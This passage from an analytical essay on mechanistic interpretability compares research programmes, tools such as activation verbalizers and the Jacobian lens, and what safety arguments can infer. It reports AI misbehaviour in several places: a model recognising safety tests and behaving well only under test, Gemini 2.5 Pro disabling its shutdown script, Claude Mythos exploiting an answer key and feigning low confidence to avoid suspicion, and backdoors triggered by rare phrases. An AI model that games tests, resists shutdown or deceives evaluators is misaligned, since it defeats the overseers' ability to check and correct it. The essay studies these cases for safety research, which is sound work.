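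Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole. Most methods in explainable AI answer narrower questions, such as which features of a loan application led to its rejection. These answers don't combine into an account of the whole system, so we can't use them to predict what it will do in new situations. Testing can't replace such an account because there are far too many possible inputs. Kästner and Crook therefore recommend the strategies of the life sciences, including decomposition and localization.

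They illustrate this with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this error, but it became easy to explain once researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. An airport scanner with a similar weakness could miss a weapon.

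The example shows that knowledge of a network's internals can reveal a weakness that tests missed. But the researchers needed to understand only a few neurons, so the example supports seeking partial understanding more than it supports seeking an account of the whole network. Kästner and Crook's argument also shows that understanding is needed, which doesn't make it more likely to be achieved. If the ontological reading is true of a network, their argument is a reason not to use that network where safety depends on understanding it.

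The success of mechanistic interpretability also depends on an assumption about people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture a *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, which connects the explanations that networks contain with explanations that people can understand. They consider this principle necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. Even if a network had perfectly separable parts, people might still be unable to understand it if there were too many parts or if their functions involved concepts nobody could learn.

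Someone who holds this principle rejects the ontological reading for the networks in question and denies that the limits of human investigators are permanent. The principle is a conjecture, so applying the rule requires assigning it a probability. If the probability is 0.7 that parts exist, 0.6 that the next method finds them if they do, and 0.5 that people can understand what it finds, the chance of a useful result is 0.21. The last factor might not apply if machines used the parts without explaining them to anyone, but the result would then not be an explanation for people.

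### The pragmatic programme

In late 2025 the DeepMind team extended its change of priorities beyond autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces a move from pursuing complete reverse engineering to working on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It recommends that each project have a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models of progress toward the project's goal. It also recommends that researchers try the simplest methods first, whether or not these involve the model's internals.

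The team expects little from complete reverse engineering in the near future because dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing, superposition can extend across layers, and self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Modern systems also produce long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is more to explain than a single run through the network. The team still says it can't rule out success with more time. Its position therefore relies on low estimates of s and high estimates of C, and doesn't need the ontological reading.

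Its main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent, apparently because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction associated with this recognition and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers understood the model very incompletely, but well enough to repair a failing test.

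In another case, the DeepMind team explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Searching for a self-preservation mechanism would have taken far more work and might have started from a false description of the behaviour.

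Nanda (2025) presented the programme in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* at the end of the year, and it soon drew objections. Leo Gao, who helped develop the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field was making real progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. He also argued that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to diagnose what is going wrong. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful.

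*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the proxy tasks themselves. Research on a model's internals takes a lot of work, and its results are judged against those of easier methods that don't require any understanding. The projects that continue will be those that improve a score, whether or not anyone understands more afterwards. This is a problem if the main benefit of understanding comes later, on systems where the easier methods fail. The rule can account for that benefit, but only as an estimate that no present-day task can check.

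### What changed in 2026

The pragmatic programme continued. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, reported that DeepMind's safety team was concentrating more on getting its methods into production. Evidence against sparse autoencoders also grew. On one synthetic dataset, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the known features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. A researcher who judged these designs by their reconstructions would greatly overestimate how many features they had recovered.

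Some newer tools don't try to list a network's parts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a survey for general readers, describes *activation verbalizers*, language models trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. In one test, Claude Mythos came across an answer key. The verbalizer's description indicated that the model chose to express low confidence in its correct answer because high confidence would look suspicious.

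A verbalizer could in principle work on a network with no separable parts, because it only has to extract information from the activations. But it is also an unexplained network, and it may output a guess when it fails to extract the information. Nanda and his collaborators introduced WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that measures how well such tools can read the intermediate results of a model's computation. The decision rule requires this kind of test, which estimates s before anyone relies on the tool.

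Another 2026 tool, Anthropic's *Jacobian lens*, does look for parts. For each word, it estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's tendency to say that word later, then averages the result over about a thousand prompts to get one direction per word. When Claude has to name the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the direction for "France" becomes active, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. If the experimenters replace it with the direction for "China", the answer changes to match. Astral Codex Ten explains that the researchers compare these directions to a global workspace. If they are right, part of what makes the model's computation integrated can be located within the model. The lens covers only concepts that a single word can express.

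Reading a model's internals may also have become more valuable. A model can do some reasoning in a single pass through the network, before it writes anything, and the more steps it can do this way, the less of its reasoning has to appear in what it writes. On an arithmetic test listed among Nanda's 2026 work, a model called Astra managed 7.2 sequential steps this way, compared with 4.1 for the next best models.

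New architectures could have the same effect. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a whole passage over many steps before producing the final text, and passes lists of numbers from one step to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied whether researchers can still follow what the model is doing. The shutdown case took little effort to solve because Gemini's reasoning was in plain English, and researchers can't count on that for every future model.

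### Comparing the alternatives

The two readings favour different kinds of work, but both leave several options open.

| Option | When it makes most sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools for existing networks | Parts probably exist, and detection rates on planted structure are improving | New tools may miss the same parts as the old ones |
| Networks trained to be decomposable | Existing networks have no good division, or finding it costs too much | The same ability takes much more computation |
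| Behavioural testing | Failures are common enough to appear in tests | Tests miss rare failures, and a model may recognize them |
| Explanations of the whole | The quantities of interest depend on the system as a whole | They rarely explain a single answer |

Training networks to be decomposable is attractive on either reading. If an existing network has no separable parts, researchers can get them only by training a different network. If the parts exist but are hard to find, it may take less work to build a network in which they are easy to find. Weight-sparse transformers show that this is possible on a small scale, but they require a lot of compute. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

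Behavioural testing doesn't depend on either reading, so researchers can fall back on it whichever is right, but it can miss rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on similar prompts is below about one in 1,000. At a million such prompts a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which can be false, as it was for Sonnet 4.5. In that case, intervening on the model's internals made a behavioural test more informative, so the two approaches can complement each other.

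### What a safety argument can infer

Suppose a developer claims that a model is safe to release because researchers found no mechanism for deception in it. If the same researchers call the network integrated, their methods failed to divide it into any mechanisms, so it isn't surprising that they didn't find one for deception. If the probability of such a mechanism was 10 per cent beforehand and the methods would detect it 20 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 8 per cent. If they would detect it 95 per cent of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

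The developer also can't argue that integration rules out a separate dangerous mechanism, because the finding of integration applies only to a certain range of inputs. Someone might have trained the model to behave differently when a rare phrase appears, and a study of ordinary text would probably never activate the mechanism responsible.

A critic can't infer that an integrated network is dangerous or uncontrollable. Lindsey's team changed the behaviour of Sonnet 4.5 without knowing how the model worked as a whole. But the effects of an intervention are hard to predict without that knowledge. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic tried to make Claude Mythos less reckless by blocking features for security risks and unsafe code, and the model became more aggressive. It had apparently been using these features to recognize that it shouldn't take a risky action.

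Even a complete list of a model's parts might not settle whether the model is deceptive. As Lewis Smith points out, calling a model deceptive describes it in terms of intentions, while interpretability research describes algorithms, and somebody has to explain how the two descriptions are related. A safety argument based on the absence of a "deception mechanism" needs that explanation as well as a high detection rate.

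The verdict does support the conclusion that a developer can't currently base a safety case on how the network's parts work together. She has to rely on something else, such as tests, monitoring or restrictions on what the model may do. If a regulator demands the functional understanding that Kästner and Crook consider necessary, the network fails on both readings. A better tool might allow the same network to pass later on the method-limit reading, but on the ontological reading the developer would have to train a different network.
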